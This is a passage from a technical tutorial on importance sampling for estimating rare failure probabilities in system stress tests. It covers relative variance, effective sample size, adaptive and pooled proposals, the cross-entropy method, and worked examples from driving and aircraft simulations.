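Let r be the probability that a draw from q fails. The average weight among failing draws must be μ/r, so that r times the average gives μ. Let D be the variance of those weights divided by the square of their average. The average squared value of a weighted sample is then r × (μ/r)² × (1 + D). Subtracting μ² gives the variance of one sample, and dividing by μ² gives its relative variance:

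relative variance = (1 + D)/r − 1 = (1 − r)/r + D/r

The relative error of an estimate from n samples is √(V/n), where V = (1 − r)/r + D/r. Yang and colleagues call the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. In plain Monte Carlo sampling, all weights are 1, so D is zero and V equals the scarcity term, (1 − μ)/μ. Both terms are zero for q*.

Making the system fail more often reduces only the scarcity term. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that this alone does not guarantee a better estimate than plain Monte Carlo. In the crosswalk example, it can make the estimate worse. With a miss probability of 0.9 under q, scarcity is 0.23 and dispersion is 1.31, giving a relative variance of 1.5. Raising the miss probability to 0.99 makes 99.7% of runs crash. Scarcity falls almost to zero,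 but dispersion rises to 12, so the tester needs about eight times as many runs for the same accuracy.

This happens because q changes the mix of crashes. Under p, 98.6% of crashes involve exactly one detection. Under q, that share falls to 47% when the miss probability is 0.9 and to 7.5% when it is 0.99. At 0.99, the estimate therefore depends mainly on a few one-detection crashes, each with a weight about 900 times that of the other crashes.

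### A worked example with one failure region

Suppose a system has a single disturbance X with a standard Gaussian distribution, and fails when X is at least 4. The true failure probability is μ = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. A natural proposal is N(4,1), a Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, which moves the centre of the distribution to the edge of the failure set. Dividing the two densities gives

w(x) = exp(−4x + 8).

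Here are three possible samples and their weights:

| Sample x | Does the system fail? | Weight w(x) | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | No | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 0 |
| 4.2 | Yes | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5.0 | Yes | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Their contributions average 5.2 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate is about 65% too high, but three samples from p would almost certainly have given zero.

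To find the relative variance, we first compute the average squared contribution. Completing the square in the exponent turns the integral into e¹⁶ × P(Z ≥ 8), where Z is a standard Gaussian, which comes to 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by μ² gives 5.5, and subtracting 1 leaves a relative variance of 4.5. Half of all draws fail, so the scarcity of failures contributes 1 and the dispersion of their likelihood ratios contributes 3.5. Plain Monte Carlo has a relative variance of about 31,600. A thousand samples from N(4,1) therefore give a relative error of about 7%, while plain Monte Carlo needs about 7 million samples for the same error.

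Other proposals for the same problem do much better or much worse:

| Proposal | Samples that fail | Scarcity | Dispersion | Relative variance | Error with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), plain Monte Carlo | 0.003% | 31,600 | 0 | 31,600 | 560% |
| N(4,1) | 50% | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.7% |
| N(6,1) | 98% | 0.02 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 18% |
| N(9,1) | over 99.9999% | almost 0 | 918,000 | 918,000 | 3,000% |
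| 4 plus an exponential with mean 1 | 100% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8% |
| 4 plus an exponential with mean 1/4 | 100% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3% |

Sampling from N(9,1) almost never produces a safe run, yet its relative variance is 29 times that of plain Monte Carlo. About 89% of μ comes from values between 4 and 4.5, and only about three in a million draws from N(9,1) fall in that range. N(9,1) satisfies the support condition, so its estimates are right on average, but many are far too low and an occasional enormous weight offsets them.

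The exponential proposals start at 4, so they never produce a safe run either. The course chapter uses a mean of 1, and Owen suggests a mean of 1/4. Just above 4, the Gaussian density falls by a factor of roughly e⁴ per unit, and so does the exponential density with mean 1/4. The weights for that proposal are therefore nearly constant, at 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for x = 4 and 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ for x = 4.5, both close to μ.

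That precision depends on knowing exactly where failure begins. If the system failed from 3.9 upwards, neither exponential proposal would sample the failures between 3.9 and 4, which would make up about a third of the new μ, but N(4,1) would still cover them.

A proposal can also be too narrow. If the Gaussian centred on 4 had a standard deviation below about 0.71, its density would fall so fast far above 4 that the average squared weight would be infinite. The estimator would still be right on average, but its variance would be infinite. Owen therefore advises against light-tailed proposals, whose density falls off much faster than p's.

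### Effective sample size

Uneven weights waste samples, and the effective sample size puts a number on the waste. For n samples with weights w₁ to wₙ it is

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size n_e is the number of equally weighted samples whose average would have the same variance as the weighted average, treating the weights as fixed. It ranges from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to n, when all weights are equal. If k of the weights are equal and the rest are zero, n_e is k. The two failing samples in the first Gaussian table have an effective sample size of 1.08 because x = 4.2 has nearly all the weight.

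*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticises the formula because it ignores the quantity being estimated. The same weighted samples can be excellent for estimating one quantity and useless for another. In the Gaussian example, n_e for all 1,000 draws from N(4,1) is typically only a handful, because a few safe draws far below 4 have huge weights. But those draws contribute nothing to the estimate of μ, which is as accurate as one from 7 million Monte Carlo samples.

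For a failure probability it makes more sense to apply the formula to the failing samples alone. Call the result n_F. It is about n r/(1 + D), so the variance formula becomes

relative error ≈ √(1/n_F − 1/n)

For N(4,1) and n = 1,000, n_F is about 181, which gives the 6.7% from before. In plain Monte Carlo, n_F is the number of failures, and uneven weights make it smaller than that. The formula uses only the weights of the samples drawn, so it cannot account for failures that the samples missed.

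Long sequences make the discount severe, as Owen found with a software project of ten tasks. Task times are exponentially distributed, some tasks cannot start until others finish, and the rare event is the project taking more than 70 days. Owen first multiplied the average length of every task by four. With this change, 10,000 samples had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one sample had 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. This time, 200,000 samples had an effective sample size of 7,470. The estimated probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling.

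Skewing disturbances that have little to do with the failure adds noise to the weights and produces few extra failures. Quadrupling the mean of one exponentially distributed task time multiplies the average squared weight by 16/7, or about 2.3. Doing this for four tasks multiplies it by about 27, and for ten tasks by about 3,900. Doubling the standard deviation of a Gaussian disturbance multiplies it by 1.51, so doubling it for all 600 random numbers in a run of Koren's crosswalk would multiply the average squared weight by more than 10¹⁰⁷.

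### When p is known only up to a constant

Sometimes a tester can compute p(x) or q(x) only up to an unknown constant factor. This happens when measurements of a structure update the distribution of its properties: Bayes' rule gives the shape of the new p, but the constant that makes it sum to 1 is often intractable. The weights are then all wrong by the same unknown factor. Self-normalised importance sampling removes the factor by dividing by the sum of the weights:

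μ̃ = Σ 1_F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ)

Stress tests often don't need this. The Gaussian disturbances in Koren's crosswalk test have a density with a known normalizing constant, and a language model's token probabilities already sum to 1.

The self-normalised estimate is biased because it is a ratio of two estimates, even though each of them is unbiased. Elvira and colleagues note that this bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the random error, but can matter when n is small.

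The support condition also becomes stricter. The average weight in the denominator must represent the whole of p, so q must be positive wherever p is, including where the system is safe. Both exponential proposals above produce only failures, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the estimate is always 1.

Self-normalised weights can still perform badly when the sampling density is positive on the safe side. N(4,1) is positive everywhere, but the lowest of 1,000 draws is typically around 0.8, and more than three-quarters of the probability under p lies below that. The denominator is therefore usually far too small, which makes the estimate several times too high. In large samples, the relative variance per sample is about 8.9 million with self-normalised weights, 4.5 with ordinary weights and 31,600 with plain Monte Carlo.

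Owen gives the best proposal for this estimator, which is proportional to p(x) × |1_F(x) − μ|. Half of its samples fail, and the rest are safe runs distributed as they are under p. Half the samples from N(4,1) also fail, but its safe samples lie mostly between 2 and 4, where p has little probability. Even with the best proposal, the relative variance is about 4 per sample, so a thousand samples cannot bring the error much below 6%. Ordinary weights have no such limit, which is a good reason to use them whenever the constants are known.

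## Which samples from a search can be reweighted?

Every formula so far assumes that the tester fixed q before the first run. Often, though, an engineer has only the log of a finished search. The engineer can still estimate a failure probability from the log if each run was a random draw from a distribution whose density they can calculate.

### What the log must contain

For every run, whether or not it failed, the log needs:

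- the starting state, the outcome, and the disturbances or the random seeds that reproduce them
- the nominal density p(x)
- the density q(x) under the version of the proposal that produced the run
- a link to a saved copy of that version, so that the engineer can also evaluate its density at other runs

Safe runs add nothing to the weighted sum, but the estimator divides by the total number of runs. The car with doubled sensor noise crashes about once in 115 runs, so if the log kept only the crashes, the estimate would be about 115 times too high. Keeping the details of the safe runs, not just their number, also lets the engineer redefine failure later without simulating again.

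Most searches change q as they learn, so the version of q matters. Delecki and colleagues' algorithm for autonomous systems stores each run's outcome with the ratio p/q from that run's round.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes similar logging for a Microsoft system that chooses news stories partly at random and learns from clicks. The system records each choice and its probability when it makes the choice. Logging the choice later is risky because an editor may have overridden it, and the recorded probability then belongs to a different story. When the researchers simulated overrides in 10% of the logged decisions, performance estimates from the faulty log and from test data differed by a factor of 3.0. With a correct log, the two estimates agreed to within 5%. A driving simulator would cause the same mismatch if it clipped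 extreme sensor errors to a physical limit but logged the density of the unclipped errors.

For a language model, q is the distribution the sampler drew from, which can differ from the model's raw output. Many samplers keep only the most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. If the kept tokens' probabilities originally sum to 0.8, a kept token with probability 0.1 has q = 0.125. A discarded token has q = 0, so the estimate omits any failure that requires it. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed reinforcement learning set-ups for language models and found that 7 of the 55 that disclosed their sampler left such a mismatch uncorrected.

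Recomputing q afterwards is also unreliable, because two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same model weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured differences of up to about 1.0 in a token's log-probability, enough to change a weight by a factor of 2.7. The reweighting method in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires the raw value recorded at the sampling step.

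### Samples from a changing proposal

A search may work in rounds, using the results so far to choose the next proposal. The samples then depend on one another, but the estimate stays unbiased if the engineer weights each sample using the proposal it was drawn from. Round k's proposal, qₖ, is fixed before the round begins, so whatever happened earlier, the new samples are ordinary draws from qₖ and their weighted average has mean μ. An average over all rounds, with each round's share set in advance, therefore also has mean μ. Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, add that the rounds' estimates are uncorrelated, so their variances combine as if the rounds were independent.

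One poorly chosen round can still make the average very inaccurate. Suppose the system fails when a standard Gaussian disturbance reaches 4, and the log holds 500 samples from N(4,1) and 500 from N(9,1), which overshoots. Weighting each sample using the density q it was drawn from gives a relative error of about 2,100%. The error comes from rare N(9,1) draws near 4. A draw of 4.2, for example, has a weight of 15 and adds 0.015 to an estimate that should be 0.00003.

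Owen and Zhou warn that giving more weight to the rounds with the smallest estimated variance biases rare-event estimates downwards. In the example, the 500 samples from N(9,1) usually include nothing below about 6. Their estimate is then roughly 10,000 times too low, but its estimated variance is also extremely small, so that round gets nearly all the weight. Owen and Zhou instead recommend fixed weights proportional to √k for round k. If the variance falls as k⁻ʸ, with y anywhere between 0 and 1, these weights give at most 12.5% more variance than the best possible ones.

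Another solution is to pool the samples, treating all N of them as draws from one mixture:

q̄(x) = (n₁q₁(x) + n₂q₂(x) + …) / N

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ 1_F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q̄(xᵢ)

Here nₖ is the number of samples from qₖ. A sample's weight no longer depends on which proposal produced it. In the example, the stray sample at 4.2 now has a weight of 0.0003 instead of 15, and the relative error falls to 9.5%. The 500 samples from N(4,1) would give the same error on their own, so including the bad round does not increase the error. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) shows that, in general, the variance with J proposals is at most J times that of the best single proposal.

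Pooling is unbiased if the proposals are fixed in advance, but it can be biased if they adapt to earlier results. Suppose a disturbance has two values, one of which causes failure, and the first proposal picks the failing value with probability 50%. If the first run fails, the tester raises this probability to 90% for the second run; otherwise it stays at 50%. Weighting each run by its own q gives μ on average, while pooling gives 0.93μ, because a failure in the first run raises the mixture density at the failing value and so lowers that failure's weight.

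*Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2009), which introduced this recycling of all past samples, left open whether the estimate converges to the right answer. *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2012) proved convergence for a modified version that recycles old samples only in the final estimate.

Pooling also requires the density of every proposal at every sample, so the number of density evaluations grows with the square of the number of rounds. To reduce this computation, Thijssen and Kappen (2018), in *Consistent Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling and Controlled Diffusions*, suggest discarding the early rounds, which usually have the worst proposals, and weighting each remaining sample using only the q it was drawn from. Their proof of convergence holds if the cut-off does not depend on the samples, as when the tester always drops the first half, but not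 if the tester picks the cut-off that gives the highest effective sample size.

### Runs that have no usable weight

A deterministic optimiser returns the same sequence every time. Its sampling probability q is zero for every other failure, so the estimate omits them however often the optimiser runs. With continuous disturbances, q has no density, so the ratio does not exist. Online ad auctions pose a similar problem. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that standard weighting cannot evaluate the losing ads, because an auction always shows the highest bidder's ad.

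The two solvers for Koren's crosswalk differ in whether their samples can be reweighted. The deep-learning solver draws every disturbance from a Gaussian distribution, so an engineer who logged the Gaussian's parameters at each step can reweight its training runs. Tree search mostly replays high-scoring seeds at the start of a run and chooses at random only later, so its random continuations show how often runs fail after that particular start rather than μ.

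Hand-picked cases have no weight because nobody knows the probability with which the engineer would have thought of them.

Removing duplicates from a list of failures invalidates the weights from the original runs. Suppose 1,000 runs of the eight-look crosswalk, with a miss probability of 0.9, produce all nine failing sequences many times, and the log keeps one copy of each. Adding the nine weights and dividing by 1,000 gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 48 times too low. Dividing by nine gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice the true value. When disturbances are discrete, adding the nominal probabilities of the distinct failures still gives a lower bound on μ. Here the list is complete, so the sum equals μ.

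### When the results decide what to run or report

Even plain Monte Carlo sampling gives a biased estimate if the results decide when to stop. Suppose a tester runs the system until the first failure, on run N, and reports 1/N. If μ is 0.001, the average report is

μ × ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ) = 0.0069,

which is nearly seven times too high. Early failures cause the excess: almost 10% of such tests end within 100 runs and give an estimate of at least 0.01.

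The correction is to choose a number of failures r in advance, at least two, stop at the r-th failure, and report (r−1)/(N−1) after N runs. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, traces this estimator to Haldane in 1945. The last run is always a failure, so the formula leaves it out of both counts, which makes the estimate right on average. If the third failure comes on run 2,501, the estimate is 2/2,500 = 0.0008, compared with 0.0012 for the uncorrected r/N. For rare failures, r/N is too high on average by a factor of about r/(r−1), which is 2 when r is 2 and 1.01 when r is 100.

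This formula works only if every run counts as 0 or 1. When weights vary, the simplest safeguard is to fix the number of runs in advance, because a tester who stops once the estimate looks stable will tend to stop before a rare, heavily weighted failure appears.

Results can also influence which cases to test next. If the cases come from a fixed list and the tester picks them at random with known probabilities, *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) provides a correction. For a list of L cases, of which the tester runs M without repeats, the m-th case has weight

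v = 1 + (L − M)/(L − m) × (1/((L − m + 1)Q) − 1),

where Q is the probability with which the tester picked it. With 100 tests from a list of 1,000, a first pick that was ten times as likely as under uniform choice has weight 0.19. Under uniform choice every weight is 1. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes the use of this estimator to evaluate models when labelling every test case would cost too much.

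### Choosing q with one set of samples and estimating with another

A tester who fits q to some samples cannot then treat those samples as draws from q. Suppose a search of the Gaussian example finds ten failing values, and the tester builds q by placing a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001 on each. The density of q at each value is then at least 40, so none of the ten weights exceeds 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, and their average is at least nine times too low. With a standard deviation of 0.0001 it would be at least 90 times too low, and the tester could get almost any small estimate by changing the standard deviation.

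A two-stage design avoids the problem. The tester uses pilot runs to choose q, then freezes q and estimates μ from new draws. For example, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) searches adaptively for likely failures, then uses importance sampling to bound the failure probability. If the pilot runs were random, weighting them by the distribution they were drawn from gives a separate unbiased estimate, which the tester can combine with the final one in fixed proportions.

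### Turning a learned failure policy into a proposal

Lipkis and Agogino, of NASA's Ames Research Center, used a two-stage design to get probabilities from adaptive stress testing. In the training stage, a reinforcement learning agent learns a failure policy π(s), which gives the disturbance to apply in state s in order to cause a likely failure. In the sampling stage the policy is frozen. At each step the simulator draws a disturbance from p and, with probability 0.95, adds π(s) to it. For disturbances with mean zero, this gives the proposal

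q(x | s) = 0.05 p(x) + 0.95 p(x − π(s)).

Because of the 5% share of p, no single step can multiply the weight of a run by more than 20.

The method was tested on a simulated aircraft that drifts sideways in gusts over a ten-step approach and fails if it lands more than one unit from the centre line. An exact formula gives a failure probability of μ = 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, so plain sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs to produce one failure on average. After 25,000 training runs, ten million weighted runs gave an estimate of 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low, with an estimated standard deviation of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³.

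That standard deviation is probably far too small. The algorithm skews the gusts but draws the aircraft's starting position from its nominal distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical failing approach starts about 0.53 from the centre line, and only one or two in ten million nominal starts are that far out. Calculating the variance from the published parameters shows that sampling the starting position this way gives a relative error of about 300%, even if the gusts are sampled ideally. The starting position also needs a skewed proposal and its own weight.

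Lipkis and Agogino also found that partly trained policies consistently gave estimates that were too low, so testers have to check that training has converged. Their method can also start from several separate failure paths instead of a policy. The simulator then picks one path for the whole run and divides by the pooled density. If it picked a new path at every step, it could combine a push to the left with a push to the right, and the aircraft would land safely in the middle.

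### Reusing the runs that train a surrogate

When a single simulation takes hours, testers often fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's output. The usual two-stage approach leaves the runs that train the surrogate out of the estimate. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) include these runs by drawing them at random from known proposals. Each proposal concentrates on inputs where the surrogate predicts failure and includes a share of p that shrinks from one proposal to the next. The algorithm stores each proposal and the number of runs drawn from it, then pools all the runs.

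One of their tests was a mathematical function with two inputs and a true failure probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵. They used about 500 evaluations and repeated the experiment ten times. The pooled estimate was consistently too low, and two-stage designs were inaccurate however they divided the budget. Renganathan and Booth got much better results by adding two terms:

- the surrogate's own failure probability, from a very large sample that costs almost nothing
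- a correction, which is the weighted average over the real runs of the true outcome minus the surrogate's prediction (1 for failure, 0 for safe)

This estimate settled close to the true value after about 200 evaluations.

However, the correction has no effect in the form they give. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process without a noise term, which passes exactly through its training data. It was trained on the same real runs used for the correction, so every prediction matches the outcome and every difference is zero. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends entirely on the surrogate, which happened to be accurate in this test. To make the correction work, the tester could compare each new batch of runs with predictions from a surrogate fitted only to earlier batches.

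## How is a sampling distribution built that reaches rare failures?

Pilot runs can guide the choice of a proposal only if some of them fail, and runs from the nominal distribution p almost never do. The usual solution is to start with runs that come close to failure. The tester fits a proposal to those, samples from it to find runs that come closer still, and repeats until the runs fail.

### The cross-entropy method

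The cross-entropy method carries out this climb with a series of thresholds. de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, trace it to an algorithm that Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997 for rare events in networks. The tester needs a danger score for every run, such as how close the car came to the pedestrian, and a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, such as Gaussians with adjustable means. The algorithm is:

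1. Draw N runs from the current proposal, which in the first round is p.
2. Rank the runs by danger and set a threshold that only the most dangerous fraction ρ reaches, usually between 1% and 10%. If this threshold lies beyond the point of actual failure, use the point of failure instead.
3. Give each run that reached the threshold its likelihood ratio w = p/q, and choose the parameters of the new proposal to maximise Σ wᵢ log q(xᵢ) over those runs.
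4. Repeat until the threshold is the point of failure. Then freeze q and estimate μ from new runs.

Step 3 is a weighted maximum-likelihood fit. It aims to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the ideal proposal q* to q. The divergence is the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over draws from q*, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Minimising it fits q to failures in the proportions in which they occur in use. The weights restore those proportions in a skewed sample.

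One round can be done by hand for the single Gaussian disturbance that causes failure from 4 upwards. Suppose the current proposal is N(2,1), and ten draws give 0.6, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.5. None of them fails. With ρ = 30% (a high value, to suit such a small sample), the threshold is 2.8 and three draws remain:

| Draw | Weight exp(−2x + 2) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
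| 2.8 | 0.0273 | 52% |
| 3.0 | 0.0183 | 35% |
| 3.5 | 0.0067 | 13% |

For a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation, the best-fitting mean is the weighted average of the draws, which is 2.96 here, so the next round samples from N(2.96,1). The unweighted average is 3.10, which is higher because N(2,1) produces high values more often than p does.

With large samples and ρ = 10%, the method needs only three rounds to get from p to a good proposal:

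| Round | Proposal | Runs that fail | Threshold | Mean of next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N(0,1) | 0.003% | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | N(1.75,1) | 1.2% | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | N(3.32,1) | 25% | 4 | 4.23 |

The final proposal, N(4.23,1), has a relative variance of 4.5 per sample. That is as low as the relative variance of N(4,1), which a tester could choose only by knowing in advance where failure begins.

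de Boer and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small network with five links whose lengths are random. The rare event is that the shortest path between two points is at least 2 units long. Five rounds of 1,000 runs raised the threshold from 0.575 to 2. The average length of the first link rose from 0.25 to 1.69, while that of the third link, which matters little to the outcome, went only from 0.10 to 0.13. A final 100,000 runs gave a probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million runs for the same error and took about 2,000 times as much computing time.

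The same tutorial also uses the algorithm for optimisation, without the weights in step 3. The proposal then usually shrinks to a single point with the best score, which suits a worst-case search but leaves the proposal too narrow to estimate μ. Splitting methods use a similar series of thresholds, but they copy the most dangerous runs instead of changing the distribution, so they need no weights.

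### When the best fit has infinite variance

The three-round example held the standard deviation at 1. Letting the algorithm fit it as well gives the estimate infinite variance, as Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*. Failures in this example cluster just above 4, so the best-fitting Gaussian has a variance of only 0.0466 (a standard deviation of 0.22), and the estimate has infinite variance for any proposal variance below 0.5 (a standard deviation of 0.71). The algorithm has minimised the KL divergence correctly, but a small divergence does not guarantee that the estimate's variance is finite.

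The proposal is a mixture of Gaussians, and their remedy is to keep each component's covariance above half that of p in every direction. The tester first moves the proposal to the failure set with unweighted fits, temporarily relaxing this limit if progress stalls, and then makes a weighted fit with the limit in force.

Lorek and colleagues tested the first stage with and without the limit on seven problems with 2 to 100 disturbances and failure probabilities between about 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻³. Without the limit, 99 of the 100 runs on five of the problems returned zero or no finite number, but no runs on the other two problems did. With the limit, none of the 140 runs across all seven problems failed in this way.

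The limit guarantees a finite variance only if p is Gaussian, and a finite variance can still be large. A small spread between runs doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In one of the seven problems, 62 random perturbations alter the parameters of an image classifier, and failure means that its error score exceeds a set level. Twenty estimates from the constrained method varied by less than 1%, but they differed by about 5% on average from a plain Monte Carlo reference value, whose error was about 2%.

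### A driving system on a simulated highway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system. The simulated car shared about 2 kilometres of a Californian motorway with five other vehicles. They tested two versions of the driving software, one that relies mainly on lidar (a laser distance sensor) and one that also uses camera images.

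The nominal distribution covers the vehicles' starting conditions and the other drivers' behaviour. The starting conditions come from bell-shaped Beta distributions with fixed limits. Each vehicle starts within a 40-metre stretch, at 10 to 20 metres per second, within a quarter of a metre of the lane's centre and within 3.6 degrees of straight ahead. The other drivers' behaviour comes from a neural network trained to imitate drivers in public traffic recordings. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several such networks and fitted a Gaussian to the 404 parameters in their last layer. Each draw from this Gaussian gives a slightly different driving style.

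Time to collision is the time until the car would hit another vehicle if both kept their current motion. The danger score is the shortest time to collision during the run, and a run counts as dangerous if its score falls below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. The estimate is therefore the probability of a crash or a very near miss.

To keep the likelihood ratios stable, O'Kelly and colleagues restricted how far the proposals could move. The cross-entropy method could shift the mean of each of the 404 parameters by at most 0.01 and could not change their spread. Under the resulting proposals, other vehicles boxed the car in, those behind it drove 20% faster, and the other drivers changed lanes and braked hard more often.

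The table gives the estimates as dangerous runs per million, with standard errors. Each of the last two columns is based on 100,000 runs for the lidar version and 50,000 for the camera version.

| Software and threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, smaller sample | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| Lidar, 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
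| Lidar, 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Camera, 0.22 s | – | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 |
| Camera, 0.25 s | – | 675 ± 113 | 452 ± 135 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling produces, but the gain in accuracy is smaller. The standard errors imply that variance fell by a factor of 2.5 for the lidar version at the 0.14-second threshold and 6.4 for the camera version at the 0.22-second threshold, but did not fall for either version at the highest threshold.

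These comparisons also leave out the runs used to find the proposal. The search for the lidar version took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo with the same total of 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at 0.14 seconds, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The search for the camera version took only 20,000 runs, so the cross-entropy method still did better than plain Monte Carlo at the lower thresholds.

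The cross-entropy estimates may also be too low. O'Kelly and colleagues compared eight thresholds, and at seven of them the cross-entropy estimate was below the best plain estimate, by up to 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds share runs, so this is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. But a proposal that is too narrow would tend to produce low estimates, and the learned starting conditions had only half the variance of the nominal ones.

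### Why long runs are difficult

In the highway test, the simulator draws the skewed disturbances once, at the start, so the weight has the same number of factors however long the drive lasts. In Koren's crosswalk test, the simulator draws new disturbances at every step, and each one adds a factor to the weight.

Suppose every step has one standard Gaussian disturbance and the proposal shifts its mean by δ. The likelihood ratio for one step is exp(−δx + δ²/2), and its average square under the proposal is exp(δ²). Over T independent steps the averages multiply, so

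mean squared weight = exp(δ²T).

A shift of half a standard deviation gives exp(0.25T). This is about 12 for 10 steps and 7 × 10¹⁰ for 100 steps.

Such a number makes importance sampling look hopeless for long runs, but it includes the safe runs, which contribute nothing to the estimate. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, derive the corresponding figure for failing runs. In this example it is

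mean squared contribution = exp(δ²T) × P₋(F),

where P₋(F) is the probability of failure if every mean were shifted by δ in the opposite direction.

Suppose the system fails when the average of 100 disturbances is at least 0.5. Under p, that average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so failure is a 5-sigma event with μ = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the disturbances were shifted in the wrong direction, failure would be a 10-sigma event with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. Multiplying this probability by 7.2 × 10¹⁰ gives a second moment of 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, only 6.7 times μ². The relative variance is therefore 5.7 per sample, hardly worse than in the example with a single disturbance. The failing runs have similar weights because the weight depends only on the sum of the disturbances, and most failing runs have a sum just above 50.

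*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. Accuracy depends on the ratio of q* to q at the failures, not on p/q over all runs. The paper refines a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the necessary number of samples is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence from q* to q. For plain sampling, this exponential is exactly 1/μ, or 3.5 million in the 100-step example. For the shifted proposal, it is about 5. A usable estimate takes many more than 5 samples, but the number no longer depends on how rare the failure is the way it does with plain sampling.

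Long runs cause trouble when the proposal shifts steps that don't affect the failure, just as Owen's first proposal for the software project lengthened tasks off the critical path. If only 10 of the 100 steps mattered, shifting the other 90 would multiply the mean squared contribution by exp(22.5), or about 6 billion. In a real crash, usually only a few moments matter, such as the seconds when the pedestrian steps into the road.

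Bai and colleagues describe another difficulty, which arises even when every step matters. Suppose a crash requires each of ten sensor errors to be at least one standard deviation, which happens with probability 10⁻⁸. Shifting each mean to 1, which centers the proposal on the most likely failure, is the natural choice but works poorly. Each error then has only a 50% chance of being large enough, so just one run in 1,024 fails. The mean squared contribution is about 8,000 times μ² with ten errors and 64 million times μ² with twenty. Shifting the mean is the wrong kind of change here. A proposal that drew every sensor error from the part of the Gaussian above 1 would equal q*, and its estimate would have no error.

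More flexible proposals have more parameters to fit. A Gaussian over the 600 random numbers in a crosswalk run has 180,300 separate variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from the few hundred most dangerous runs in a round. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) reduces this number by letting each component of a mixture vary freely in only a few directions, with equal spread in all the others.

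### Proposals that depend on the state

For runs with many steps, a proposal can instead depend on what is happening in the simulation. The ideal proposal has to do this, as in the eight-look crosswalk example.

Delecki and colleagues use a Gaussian proposal q(x | s) for the next disturbance x given the current state s. Two small neural networks compute its mean and covariance from the state. The same networks serve every step, so the number of parameters does not grow with the length of the run. The proposal can leave disturbances close to nominal when they do not matter, which keeps those factors of the weight close to 1.

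Training minimises the forward KL divergence, from q* to q, as the cross-entropy method does. This divergence averages over failures, so it becomes very large if q gives little probability to failures that are common under p. The reverse KL divergence, from q to q*, averages over draws from q and can be small even if q gives some failures zero probability.

The difficulty is again that the tester has no failures to average over at first. Delecki and colleagues replace the sharp boundary between safe and failing runs with a gradual one. If f is the danger score of a run and γ is the failure threshold, the relaxed failure distribution is proportional to

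p(run) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(f − γ)/β)).

With β = 0.01, the value they used, the second factor is 0.5 for a run exactly at the threshold, 0.007 for a run that falls short by 0.05, and 0.993 for a run that exceeds it by 0.05. A safe run that nearly fails therefore gets more weight than one that stays far from failure.

The algorithm keeps a set of runs that gradually comes to resemble this relaxed distribution:

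1. Sample one new run from q for each run in the set.
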